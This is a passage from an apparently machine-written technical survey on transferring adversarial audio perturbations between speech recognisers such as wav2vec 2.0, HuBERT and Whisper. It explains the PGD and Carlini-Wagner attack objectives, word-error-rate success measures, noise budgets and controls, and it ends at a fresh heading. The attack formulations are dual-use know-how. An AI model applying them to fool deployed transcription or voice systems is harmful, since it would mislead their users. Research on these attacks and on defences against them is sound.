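# Transfer of adversarial audio examples between speech recognition models of different size and architecture

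## How do the two kinds of recogniser work, and what is a transferred attack?

Speech recognisers are computer models that turn recorded speech into text. People use them to caption videos, take dictation and run voice assistants. Like other neural networks, they have a weakness that ordinary testing does not reveal. Someone with access to a recogniser's weights can compute a faint noise that, when added to a recording, makes the recogniser transcribe the wrong words, although a listener still hears the right ones. The added noise is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered recording is called an adversarial example. An attacker usually lacks access to a private recogniser's weights, so they have to compute the noise on a public model and then try it on the private one. If the noise works on the private model too, it has transferred.

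Experiments on transfer mostly involve two designs of recogniser. In a CTC (connectionist temporal classification) model, a network labels each short slice of audio separately, and a fixed rule turns the labels into text. In an encoder-decoder model, one network (the encoder) turns the audio into a series of vectors, and a second (the decoder) writes the text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before it.

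### A CTC model, frame by frame

Suppose someone says "cat" in a recording that lasts half a second. At the usual rate of 16,000 samples per second, the recording is a list of 8,000 numbers, called the raw waveform. The model introduced in *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) takes this list as input, after scaling it to zero mean and unit variance. Convolutional layers slide along the waveform in steps of about 20 milliseconds, covering 25 milliseconds at a time, and produce one vector, or frame, per step. Half a second yields 24 frames. A Transformer then updates each frame's vector through attention, a mechanism that can draw on information from every other frame. A last layer converts each vector into probabilities over a small set of labels. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021), which describes a model of nearly the same build, uses 29 labels: the 26 letters, a space,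 an apostrophe and a special label called "blank". With these labels, the output for "cat" is a table of 24 rows and 29 columns.

Older CTC models first compute a spectrogram, a record of the sound's energy at each frequency over time. The remaining steps are the same.

The table has 24 rows and the word has three letters, but the training data doesn't mark which rows belong to which letter. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves and colleagues, 2006) proposed the solution that gives CTC models their name. The blank label stands for no letter. To turn frame labels into text, CTC first merges each run of identical labels into one and then deletes the blanks. With a hyphen for the blank, "cc-aaa--t" becomes "cat". A double letter needs a blank in the middle, so "hel-lo" gives "hello", but "hello" without the blank gives "helo". The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern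 Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly gives "C-A-A-T" as one way of arriving at "CAT". The blank between the two As keeps them separate, so the result is "CAAT".

Many different label sequences collapse to the same text. CTC calls each of them an alignment and defines the probability of a text as the sum over all its alignments. Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, writes it as

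$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_{A\in\mathcal{A}_{X,Y}}\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t(a_t\mid X)$$

Here X is the recording, Y is the text, T is the number of frames, and 𝒜 with its subscripts is the set of alignments that collapse to Y. Alignment A gives frame t the label a_t, and p_t is the probability that the network assigns to that label at that frame. Suppose a recording has two frames, and the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4 in each.

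| Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Text after the collapse | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | a | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| a | blank | a | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| blank | a | a | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| blank | blank | nothing | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |

Three rows yield "a", so P("a") = 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84. Training minimises the CTC loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct text. If the correct text is "a", the loss is −ln 0.84, or about 0.17.

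For real recordings, the sum has many terms. By Hannun's formula, "cat" has 296,010 alignments in 24 frames, and a text of fifty letters in a hundred frames has on the order of 10⁴⁰. Dynamic programming keeps the computation manageable by merging alignments that have reached the same letter at the same frame. The loss is also differentiable, since it consists of sums and products. Its gradient can therefore be computed back through the whole network, to the weights when an engineer trains the model or to the recording when somebody attacks it.

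Once the model is in use, it has to turn the table into one text. Greedy decoding takes the most likely label in each frame and collapses the result. This usually works, but if the two numbers in the example are swapped, so that "a" has 0.4 and the blank 0.6, greedy decoding picks two blanks and outputs an empty text, even though P("a") is 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.64. Beam search avoids this mistake by keeping several candidate texts at every step and adding up the probabilities of the alignments that lead to each.

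CTC is simple, but it assumes that, given the recording, the label at one frame does not depend on the labels at the others. Hannun gives the example of a speaker who says "triple A". Both "triple A" and "AAA" are fair transcripts, and if the first letter is "A", the second should be "A" as well, but a CTC model cannot represent that link. Each frame's probabilities still reflect the whole recording, through the Transformer. To account for the links between output letters, engineers often add a separate language model during beam search.

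### An encoder-decoder model, token by token

The main encoder-decoder model in the transfer literature is Whisper, which OpenAI released with *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022). Whisper works on windows of 30 seconds, so the half-second "cat" is followed by 29.5 seconds of silence. The software first converts the waveform into a log-mel spectrogram, and the network receives only the spectrogram. Every 10 milliseconds, the software takes a window of 25 milliseconds, measures the strength of the sound in 80 frequency bands, narrow for low pitches and wider for high ones, and takes logarithms. Thirty seconds give 3,000 columns of 80 numbers, and the word fills roughly the first 50 columns. Two convolutional layers halve the number of columns, and a Transformer encoder turns them into 1,500 vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds.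 At this point Whisper resembles wav2vec 2.0, which also produces a row of vectors at nearly the same spacing.

What follows is different. Whisper's decoder does not label the vectors one at a time. It starts from a few control tokens, which set the language, the task (transcription or translation into English) and whether to print time stamps, and then writes text tokens. These are subwords, pieces from a fixed vocabulary in which a common word may be a single piece and a rare one several. For each new token the decoder uses attention twice over, drawing on the encoder's vectors and on the tokens already written, and it carries on until it produces an end marker. Models that work this way are called autoregressive. The probability of the text is a product along the sequence,

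$$P(Y\mid X)=\prod_i P(y_i\mid X, y_{<i})$$

where y_i is the i-th token and y_{<i} stands for all the tokens before it. There is no sum over alignments and no blank. The training loss is the cross-entropy, the sum of −ln P over the correct tokens. If a transcript has two tokens and the model gives them 0.9 and 0.8, the probability of the text is 0.72 and the loss about 0.33.

During training the decoder receives the correct earlier tokens, but in use it receives only its own guesses, so one wrong token can cause errors in later ones. Chan, Jaitly and colleagues (2015), in *Listen, Attend and Spell*, found this problem in an earlier encoder-decoder design. When they fed the decoder its own guesses one time in ten during training, the share of wrong words on clean voice searches fell from 16.2% to 14.1%. Beam search also helps by extending several partial transcripts side by side and keeping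 the most probable, five in Whisper's case.

Listen, Attend and Spell (LAS) appears often in attack papers. Its "listener" is a recurrent encoder, a network that processes the frames in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones. It takes 40 log-mel bands as input and shortens the sequence eightfold. Its "speller" is a recurrent decoder that writes characters, using attention to find the relevant stretch of audio for each. Chan and colleagues presented avoiding CTC's independence assumption as the key improvement over earlier models. Some later papers use "LAS" more loosely for any encoder-decoder recogniser, including those built from Transformers.

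Whisper also stands out for its training data. Radford and colleagues collected 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. Of these, 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 paired foreign speech with English translations. They call this weak supervision because nobody checked the transcripts individually, though automatic filters removed many bad ones. The original models come in five sizes, from 39 million to 1,550 million parameters.

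Many commercial live transcription services use a third design, the transducer, which adds to CTC a small network that conditions each label on the labels before it. The paper *CR-CTC* (2024) lists transducers among the prominent current methods.

### The CTC models in the experiments

DeepSpeech 2, from 2015, is the oldest CTC model that recurs in this research. It works on spectrograms with recurrent layers, and its developers trained it on up to 12,000 hours of transcribed speech. The University of Edinburgh's lecture *End-to-end systems 1* describes its forerunner, Deep Speech, which has three plain layers, one recurrent layer that runs in both directions, and an output layer for letters, apostrophe, space and blank. The best-known attack on a CTC model used Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech, but later papers sometimes list the attack under DeepSpeech 2.

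The newer CTC models learn in two stages. Transcribed speech is scarcer than untranscribed recordings, so engineers first train the encoder on recordings alone. They hide parts of the audio and train the model to predict something about the hidden parts from the rest. This is called self-supervised pretraining, and it needs no transcripts because the answers come from the recordings themselves. Engineers then add an output layer and fine-tune the network on transcribed speech with the CTC loss. Pretraining can greatly reduce the amount of transcribed speech needed. Baevski and colleagues pretrained a model on 53,200 hours of audiobooks and fine-tuned it on ten minutes of transcribed speech. Combined with a language model, it got 4.8% of the words wrong on the clean test recordings of LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read English.

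The exercises vary between models. In wav2vec 2.0, training hides about half the frames, and the model has to pick the correct vector for each hidden frame from 101 candidates. One candidate is the true vector, rounded to an entry in a codebook that the model learns during training, and the other 100 are distractors from elsewhere in the same recording. This objective is called contrastive because the model only has to come closer to the right answer than to the wrong ones. HuBERT uses classification instead. Before training starts, a clustering algorithm sorts the frames of the training speech into 100 groups by their acoustic features, and the model then predicts the group number of each hidden frame. For the next round, Hsu and colleagues clustered the model's own internal vectors into 500 groups. The possible answers stay fixed throughout a round and are the same for every recording.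 Data2Vec (Baevski, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) receives a recording with parts missing and predicts the vectors that a copy of the model computes from the complete recording, so each answer contains information from the entire input.

MMS (Massively Multilingual Speech) applies wav2vec 2.0 at a much larger scale. In *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*, Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues (2023) pretrained on 1,406 languages and built a single recogniser for 1,107 of them. *TalTech Systems for the Interspeech 2025 ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (2025) describes a version, MMS-1B-all, that adds small adapter layers and a separate output layer for each language to a shared model with frozen weights.

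| Family | Input | Output | Speech in training | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | raw waveform | characters, CTC | up to 53,200 hours unlabelled, up to 960 transcribed | 95M, 317M |
| HuBERT | raw waveform | characters, CTC | up to 60,000 hours unlabelled, up to 960 transcribed | 95M, 317M, 964M |
| Data2Vec | raw waveform | characters, CTC | 960 hours of LibriSpeech in the models most often attacked | about 90M, 300M |
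| MMS-1B-all | raw waveform | characters, CTC | about 500,000 hours unlabelled, 44,700 transcribed | 1,000M |
| Whisper | log-mel spectrogram | subwords, encoder-decoder | 680,000 hours with transcripts | 39M, 74M, 244M, 769M, 1,550M |

wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Data2Vec are near-copies of one another as networks. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, point out that the field has even settled on standard sizes for them, with 12, 24 or 48 Transformer layers. A comparison between two of these models therefore changes the pretraining and leaves the architecture almost untouched.

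### Any error, or one particular sentence

In this section, x is the recording, f is the recogniser, y is the correct transcript and δ is the perturbation, a list of numbers as long as x. The recogniser receives x + δ. An untargeted attack succeeds if the transcript is wrong in any way. A targeted attack succeeds only if the transcript is a sentence the attacker chose in advance, called the target sentence. In the basic form of both, called a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and gradients of the model under attack.

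The usual untargeted method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, a study of attacks on Whisper, state its objective as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p<\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\,y)$$

The loss ℒ is the model's training loss, which is CTC loss for wav2vec 2.0 and cross-entropy for Whisper. The norm ‖δ‖_p measures the size of the perturbation. With p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single sample, and with p = 2 it is the square root of the summed squares, which grows with the energy of the noise. The bound ε limits that size, and researchers often set it from a signal-to-noise ratio, the energy of the speech relative to that of the noise in decibels. At each small step, PGD computes how the loss changes with every sample of δ and moves δ in the direction that increases the loss. If δ then exceeds the bound, the algorithm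 projects it back to the nearest permitted value. Unlike training, PGD changes only the recording and keeps the model's weights fixed.

A small change in frame probabilities may be enough to change the transcript. In the two-frame example, if a perturbation lowers the probability of "a" from 0.6 to 0.4 in both frames, greedy decoding produces an empty transcript instead of "a".

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, set out to make DeepSpeech write any phrase they liked. Their objective was

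$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\ell(x+\delta,\,t)\quad\text{such that}\quad dB_x(\delta)\le\tau$$

Here t is the target sentence, and ℓ is the CTC loss measured against t, so that a low value means the model finds the target sentence probable. The constant c weighs this loss against the energy of the noise. The last part limits the peak loudness of the noise relative to the recording, dB_x(δ), to a ceiling τ. Whenever the optimisation found a solution, Carlini and Wagner lowered τ and resumed, until they could get no further. For Whisper, Olivier and Raj use the variant

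$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty<\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\,y_t)+c\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

with y_t as the target sentence and ε as the ceiling. The constant has changed places. In the original a larger c favours hitting the target sentence, and in the variant it favours quieter noise, so a value of c from one paper means nothing in the other.

A targeted attack is much harder because it has to produce one specific transcript, whereas PGD can end at whichever wrong transcript is closest. On a CTC model, the labels of all the frames together have to collapse to the target sentence. On an encoder-decoder model, each token of the target has to be the most likely one at its step. Olivier and Raj found the first token of Whisper's output so hard to change that they gave its loss double weight. On the medium-sized Whisper, PGD took 200 steps and about two minutes per recording, while the targeted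 attack took 2,000 steps and about 25 minutes. Longer targets also required more noise. On DeepSpeech, Carlini and Wagner needed roughly 0.1 decibels more for each additional character, but they still succeeded every time, with noise that was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording.

Researchers disagree on whether untargeted attacks matter. Carlini and Wagner thought them mostly uninteresting, since an attacker gains little when a recogniser misspells "sentence" as "sentense". Olivier and Raj take them seriously and give the example of hateful speech that gets past an automatic filter because the transcript is garbage. Whether an attack matters depends largely on how bad the transcript becomes, so experiments report the word error rate (the number of wrong words relative to the length of the correct transcript) rather than just counting transcripts that contain a mistake.

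### From one model to another

A transferred attack computes a perturbation δ on one recogniser, the source model, and uses it against another, the target model. The attacker has full access to the source model's weights and computes δ with PGD, the Carlini-Wagner objective or some other method, then adds it to the recording and feeds the result to the target model. The computation uses no gradients from the target model. Papers also call the source model a surrogate or proxy, and Olivier and colleagues call the target model the private model. The terms "target model" and "target sentence" are unrelated, although a targeted attack that transfers involves both. An attack can have more than one source model. Olivier and colleagues added up the losses of two models to compute their perturbations and used a third to decide which version to keep. All three count as sources because they all shaped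 the noise.

An attack can fail to transfer even when the network stays the same and only the decoding procedure changes. Carlini and Wagner refined their loss so that it no longer penalised letters that were already right, which lowered the average noise from 31 to 38 decibels below the recording. The refined perturbations were only sure to work with greedy decoding. With beam search, the transcripts often moved towards the target sentence but did not match it.

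The experiments test how far a perturbation transfers between models, and pairs of models differ in how much they have in common. The closest pairs share weights, and Olivier and Raj (2022) built pairs of this kind in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*. They took encoder-decoder models trained partly with a CTC loss on the encoder, detached the encoder, and ran it with CTC decoding as a separate recogniser. The two recognisers in each pair share every encoder weight and differ only in how they turn the encoder's vectors into text.

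The next pair of models shares the same pretraining. The same study includes two wav2vec 2.0 models that start from one pretrained encoder, one fine-tuned on 100 hours of transcribed speech and the other on 960, so their weights now differ. The same relationship arises when a company downloads a public encoder and fine-tunes it privately.

Models in the same family may share no weights. The Base and Large versions of wav2vec 2.0 differ in size and starting weights but share a design and a pretraining objective. Two copies of DeepSpeech 2 with different random starting weights also count as the same family, as do wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT in a looser sense.

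Models from different families differ most, especially wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper. Wav2vec 2.0 takes a raw waveform and labels characters frame by frame, after pretraining on audiobooks without transcripts. Whisper takes a log-mel spectrogram and writes subwords in sequence, and it was trained on captioned audio of many kinds. If a perturbation made for one model fails on the other, one or more of these differences could be the reason, and we cannot tell which from a single pair of models.

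## How is transfer measured in word error rate?

Researchers nearly always use word error rate (WER), the usual measure of a recogniser's accuracy, to measure how well a perturbation transfers to a second model. The same transcripts can yield very different figures depending on what the transcripts are compared with and how the results are averaged.

### Counting the wrong words

WER compares a transcript with a reference, normally the correct text. A program lines up the two in the way that needs the fewest edits. It then counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I), and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

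$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

The command "turn off the kitchen light" has five words. If a recogniser misses the first word and writes "off the kitchen light", the alignment still matches the other four words, although each is one place early. The only error is one deletion, so the WER is 1/5, or 20%. If a perturbation changes the transcript to "turn on the kitchen lights", there are two substitutions and the WER is 2/5, or 40%. Another perturbation might make the recogniser repeat words and write "turn off the kitchen light the kitchen light the kitchen light". All five original words are correct, but there are six insertions, so the WER is 6/5, or 120%.

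Word error rate can exceed 100% only when the transcript contains insertions, because each substitution or deletion accounts for a different word of the reference. An empty transcript scores exactly 100%. In *TransferBreaker*, a study of attacks on fine-tuned recognisers, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) measured 171% for MMS-1B under a white-box attack on Portuguese speech. They attribute such figures to "insertion/deletion errors", but deletions alone cannot produce them.

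WER ignores meaning, a limitation that *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (2026) discusses. Writing "on" for "off" adds 20 percentage points, and so does writing "lights" for "light". The transcript with a WER of 40% would switch the light on instead of off, while the one with a WER of 120% still contains the right command.

Whisper and similar models also sometimes loop, repeating a word or phrase until they reach their length limit, and one such transcript can shift the average WER for a whole test set. *asr_eval* (2026), which presents a toolkit for scoring recognisers, therefore counts any run of more than four insertions as four. The looping command would then score 80%. This cap is imperfect because it also applies to long insertions of invented text without repetition, which mislead a reader more. Another option is to report the insertion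 rate, I/N, next to the WER, as *Beyond WER* (2026) does in a test of software that writes up medical consultations. The insertion rate is especially useful for attacks on Whisper, since its decoder can go on writing words that nobody spoke.

### High is good for one attack and bad for the other

An untargeted attack succeeds when the WER between the output and the true transcript is high, and a targeted attack succeeds when the WER between the output and the target sentence is low. Olivier and Raj list both kinds of WER side by side. Between two of their models that share an encoder, the WER was 121% for the untargeted attack and 85.8% for the targeted one. The untargeted attack therefore ruined the transcripts, while the targeted attack almost completely failed, because its output had little in common with the target sentence.

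Olivier and colleagues converted both readings into success rates between 0 and 1, where higher is always better for the attacker:

$$\mathrm{TASR}=\max\bigl(1-\mathrm{WER}(f(x+\delta),\,y_t),\;0\bigr)$$

$$\mathrm{UASR}=\min\bigl(\mathrm{WER}(f(x+\delta),\,y),\;1\bigr)$$

TASR is the targeted attack success rate, UASR is the untargeted attack success rate, y is the true transcript and y_t is the target sentence. Suppose the speaker says "turn off the kitchen light", the attacker wants "open the front door now", and the recogniser writes "open the front floor now". The output has one error in five words against the target sentence, so TASR is 0.8. Its WER against the true transcript is 100%, so UASR is 1. Without the caps, a transcript that is much too long, for example because the recogniser loops, could push TASR below zero or UASR above one.

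Neither rate is the share of recordings on which the attack succeeded. A TASR of 50% could mean that the model transcribed half of each target sentence, or that it transcribed the whole target sentence for half the recordings and none of it for the others. Olivier and Raj use "success rate" for the share of recordings on which the attack reached its target, so the two papers' percentages are not comparable.

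For weak attacks, Olivier and colleagues also compute both rates from the character error rate (CER), which measures errors by letter instead of by word. CER is usually lower than WER, because a single wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error in WER. For instance, Nafez and colleagues' transferred attacks on ordinary fine-tuned models averaged a WER of 92.6% and a CER of 48.3%.

A targeted success rate based on characters has a chance level well above zero, because any two English sentences share some letters in the same order. Olivier and colleagues found that two random sentences differ by about 80 to 85% of their characters, so an attack that does nothing can score 15 to 20%, and a score below about 20% is not evidence of transfer. Between the Base versions of wav2vec 2.0 and Data2Vec, they measured character-level success of 37.9% in one direction and 20.6% in the other, with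 word-level success of zero in both. The 37.9% suggests that the attack brought the transcript's letters closer to the target sentence without producing its words, while the 20.6% is barely distinguishable from chance.

The 20% line is only a rough guide. Some pairs in the same study scored between 2 and 8%, lower than two random sentences would, probably because of differences in length. The recordings in that experiment were up to 14 seconds long and many of the target sentences were short, so surplus letters counted as insertions and pushed the CER towards 100%. Scoring each recording's clean transcript against its own target sentence would give a more exact floor.

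### From single recordings to a whole test set

An experiment covers hundreds of recordings, and there are several ways to combine them. Suppose a recogniser makes no mistakes on three clean recordings and makes these errors once the perturbation is added:

| Recording | Words in reference | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short command | 5 | 6 | 120% |
| Sentence | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| Long sentence | 30 | 3 | 10% |

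Corpus WER adds up all the errors and divides by all the reference words:

$$\mathrm{WER}_{\text{corpus}}=\frac{\sum_i (S_i+D_i+I_i)}{\sum_i N_i}$$

The pooled WER for the three recordings is 12/50, or 24%. The mean of their separate WERs is 50%, because the short command counts as much as the long sentence. The median is 20%. A researcher can also report the share of recordings whose WER rises by at least a set threshold. Here, all three rise by at least 10 percentage points, and one of the three rises by at least 50.

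Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, report most of these figures for a single attack. Their system uses a language model to predict what a speaker will say next from the first seconds of a recording, called the prefix, and then adds a three-second perturbation to the speech that follows. Against wav2vec 2.0 Large, the strongest version reached a corpus WER of 35.6% and a mean WER of 49.6%. The mean is higher because of the shorter recordings. The median WER was 93.3% for recordings with 6 to 15 words and 27.2% for those with 16 or more, since three seconds of noise cover most of a short recording but only part of a long one.

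When a perturbation covers only part of the audio, counting errors inside that part alone shows how strongly the noise acts where it is present. Xie and colleagues call this measure the target-window WER. They tested perturbations made for wav2vec 2.0 on HuBERT. With a one-second prefix, the WER over the whole test corpus was 19%, while the median WER inside the three-second window was 55.6%, and 51% of the recordings got worse by at least 10 points. They write this last share as ASR@τ, for "attack success rate" at threshold τ. It indicates how many recordings are affected. The median alone can hide this, because it can stay at zero even if almost half the transcripts are ruined.

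Short references inflate every figure that gives each recording equal weight. Three invented words add 15 points to the WER of a 20-word sentence and 100 points to that of a three-word one. In *HALAS* (2026), a collection of transcripts in which people marked invented text, recordings cluster at exact multiples of 100% because many of the clips are short. With a one-word reference, the WER cannot fall between 0 and 100%. Xie and colleagues argue that the threshold share avoids this inflation because it depends only on whether the WER rose by 10 points. It does avoid inflation from very large values, but short recordings still cross the threshold more easily. One wrong word in a five-word sentence raises the WER by 20 points, while a 20-word sentence needs two wrong words to reach 10.

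The choice of test set can matter more than the attack. One perturbation generator trained on LibriSpeech raised the median WER of the same wav2vec 2.0 model by 33 points on LibriSpeech and by 183 points on Common Voice, a collection of clips that volunteers record at home. Common Voice clips last 5.3 seconds on average, against 12.7 seconds in the LibriSpeech training set. They are also harder to transcribe, and wav2vec 2.0 got about 26% of the words wrong without any attack. The experiment does not separate the effects of length and difficulty. Two transfer figures are comparable only if they come from the same recordings, or at least from recordings of similar length and difficulty.

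### How much of the attack survives

To describe transfer in one number, Xie and colleagues divide the WER on the target model by the WER that the same attack reaches on its source model. They call the result the transfer-retention ratio. With a two-second prefix, perturbations made for wav2vec 2.0 gave a WER of 32.72% on wav2vec 2.0 and 19.04% on HuBERT, a retention of 58%. In the other direction, perturbations made for HuBERT gave 25.17% on HuBERT and 3.85% on wav2vec 2.0:

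$$\frac{3.85}{25.17}\approx 15\%$$

It sounds as if 15% of the attack survived. But both recognisers get about 2% of the words wrong on clean recordings, and the ratio counts those errors as part of the attack. Even a perturbation with no effect on wav2vec 2.0 would have "retained" 2/25.17, or about 8%. It is better to subtract each model's clean WER first:

$$R=\frac{W_T^{\text{adv}}-W_T^{\text{clean}}}{W_S^{\text{adv}}-W_S^{\text{clean}}}$$

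W is the WER, the subscripts T and S stand for the target and source models, and "adv" marks the perturbed recordings. For HuBERT to wav2vec 2.0 this gives

$$R=\frac{3.85-2}{25.17-2}=\frac{1.85}{23.17}\approx 8\%$$

The corrected figure is about half the original. In the other direction, the correction changes the ratio only from 58% to about 55%. We calculated these corrected ratios ourselves; Xie and colleagues report only the uncorrected ones. We recommend subtracting the clean WER in every case, because the error from leaving it in is largest where transfer is weakest, which is also where people are most likely to dispute whether any transfer occurred. The error also grows with the target model's clean WER. Whisper-small has a clean WER of about 4% on the same recordings, so if an attack reached 35.6% on its source model and had no effect on Whisper-small, the uncorrected ratio would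 still be 11%.

Even the corrected ratio is incomplete without the absolute figures. With a one-second prefix, both directions retain about half of the effect (51% and 52%). But the perturbations made for wav2vec 2.0 added 17 points to HuBERT's WER, while those made for HuBERT added only 10 points to wav2vec 2.0's. The ratios match because the perturbations made for HuBERT also had less effect on the model they were made for.

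### How loud the perturbation is

Any recogniser fails if the noise is loud enough, so a WER means little without the strength of the perturbation. The usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR}(\delta,x)=10\,\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}$$

The squared norms are the energies of the recording and the perturbation. For a given recording, each 10-decibel increase in the signal-to-noise ratio divides the perturbation's energy by ten. Amplitude scales with the square root of energy, so a 20-decibel increase divides the perturbation's typical amplitude by ten.

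| SNR | Noise energy relative to speech | Noise amplitude relative to speech | Rough guide in Olivier and Raj |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 1/100 | 1/10 | acceptable: listeners still understand the speech |
| 30 dB | 1/1,000 | about 1/32 | lower end of "imperceptible" |
| 40 dB | 1/10,000 | 1/100 | upper end of "imperceptible" |

Olivier and Raj describe these levels as approximate, because hearing does not follow such norms closely. (Their printed formula puts the factor of 20 inside the logarithm, but their conversion from SNR to a noise bound confirms that it belongs in front.) Nafez and colleagues worked at 27 dB, where the noise has about 1/500 of the energy of the speech. Their perturbed recordings scored 0.97 on a standard intelligibility scale from 0 to 1, and 3.0 on a sound quality scale that ends at about 4.5. The loss in quality came mostly from a faint hiss in the pauses between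 words. A careful listener may therefore notice the noise at this level but will still understand everything.

Experiments with the same reported SNR can add different amounts of noise. Xie and colleagues compute SNR over the three seconds that contain the perturbation. If a 12-second recording is equally loud throughout, 20 dB over those three seconds corresponds to 26 dB over the whole recording. Olivier and colleagues fixed the largest change to any sample at 0.015, which gave an average SNR of 30 dB, so quiet recordings got relatively more noise than loud ones. Carlini and Wagner's decibel figures are not SNRs because they compare peaks.

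### What a claim of transfer needs beside it

The first step is to measure the target model's clean WER, which is its error rate on the same recordings without the perturbation. Without it, nobody can tell how many of the errors come from the perturbation.

Another control is random noise at the same SNR. If it raises the WER as much as the perturbation does, the recogniser is merely sensitive to noise and nothing specific has transferred. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, white noise at 20 dB left the WER of wav2vec 2.0 within 0.2 points of its clean value. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, added a stricter control by shifting the finished perturbation in time, which preserves its energy and mixture of frequencies but breaks its alignment with the speech. On HuBERT, one of the models they had used to compute the perturbation, the WER was 192.84% with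 the original perturbation, 13.92% with the shifted version and 9.83% with random noise of equal energy. Nearly all the errors caused by the perturbation therefore depended on its alignment with the recording.

The noise control is even more important for measures other than WER. Zhang and colleagues also measured how many codes changed in the output of a speech tokenizer, which turns sound into a sequence of codes for a language model. Their perturbation changed 99.88% of the codes, but random noise changed 56.12%, so the first figure alone makes the attack look more effective than it was.

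A third control is a white-box attack on the target model at the same SNR, which roughly estimates the most damage that noise of that strength could do. Nafez and colleagues trained a medium-sized Whisper model for Polish to resist transferred attacks. Its WER was 12.0% on clean speech and 24.2% under perturbations computed on the public base model, which suggests a fairly robust recogniser. Under perturbations computed on the defended model itself, its WER was 57.5%. The training had blocked much of the transfer, but anyone with the model's weights could still fool it easily. If the white-box attack also fails, the noise budget may be too small for the test to measure transfer. Xie and colleagues tested their perturbations on Whisper without this control, which they left to future work.

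Sample size matters because WER varies so much from one recording to the next. Olivier and colleagues' main experiment used 85 recordings, while Xie and colleagues used between 859 and 1,850, depending on how many were long enough. The mean WER of 49.6%, from 1,850 recordings, has a 95% confidence interval of 47.3 to 51.9%. With the same spread but only 85 recordings, the interval would extend almost 11 points on either side of the mean. Xie and colleagues assume a normal distribution, which is reasonable for a mean over so many recordings. For corpus WER or small samples, resampling is safer. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) draws as many clips as the test set contains, allowing repeats, and recomputes the measure. It does this 1,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

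Such intervals account for the choice of recordings but not for chance variation in producing the attack. Xie and colleagues trained a separate generator for each combination of prefix and delay. The 3.85% used to calculate the 15% retention ratio comes from the generator with a two-second prefix and no delay. The corresponding figures for delays of half a second and one second were 9.01% and 11.99%, even though a delay should make the attack harder. The very low retention may therefore be specific to one trained generator, and several training runs would be needed to find out.

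Tuning an attack on the target model, which is supposed to be unknown, can also inflate measured transfer. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by choosing each attack's settings only from its results on the source model, using separate recordings.

### Why budgets do not carry over between kinds of attack

SNR is suited to attacks that add noise to the speech, but some attacks instead play a short adversarial sound before the speaker begins and leave the speech itself untouched. The SNR is then infinite during the speech, because no noise was added to it, and there is no speech to compare the adversarial sound with while it plays. An SNR for the whole recording would depend mainly on how long the person speaks, which has little to do with how noticeable the sound is.

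Liao and colleagues use another kind, resynthesised speech. They convert a recording into the internal vectors of a pretrained speech model, change those vectors slightly, and have a vocoder (a network that generates sound) build a new waveform from them. The budget limits the change in the vectors to a tenth of their overall size. The new waveform need not match the old one sample by sample even if the two sound alike, so SNR can be very misleading. For example, a pure tone delayed by half a cycle sounds the same, but its peaks now fall where its troughs were. The difference between the two has four times the energy of the tone, which gives an SNR of −6 dB, as if the noise were louder than the signal.

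For this reason, Liao and colleagues call exact matching of norms across these attacks "not meaningful" and match the attacks by sound quality instead. They used three programs that predict how listeners would rate a recording, discarded any attack setting that scored below 2.5 on any of them, and took the most damaging remaining setting for each attack. This is more sensible than comparing decibels, but still loose. Clean speech scored between 3.07 and 3.76, so two attacks could both pass even if one scored close to clean speech and the other just above 2.5.

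Resynthesis also needs a control other than random noise, because the vocoder alone might cause errors. When Liao and colleagues ran their method without the part that attacks the recogniser, Whisper-small's WER was 6.6%, close to the 4.75% for the original recordings. With that part included, it was 75.43%. Ten volunteers could not tell the original from the altered version in 86% of the pairs, and they got 5.47% of the words wrong when they transcribed the altered speech. Human transcription also works for added noise and for sounds played before the speech, so it is a better common measure for comparing attacks than any single noise budget.

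## Why did early CTC recognisers share almost no targeted adversarial examples?

In the first experiments on transfer between recognisers, targeted attacks almost always failed. Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested each perturbation only on the DeepSpeech model they had computed it for, and left transfer as an open question. Zeng, Su and colleagues tested transfer soon afterwards in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018). They chained two attacks, one on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 and one on DeepSpeech 0.1.1, to try to fool both versions with a single recording, but never succeeded. They also took perturbations made for Kaldi, an open-source recogniser of an older design, and tried them on a copy of Kaldi that differed only in the setting for how many frames the model skips. Those failed too. The failures were useful to Zeng and colleagues, who wanted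 to detect attacks by comparing the transcripts of several recognisers.

### The same training, twice

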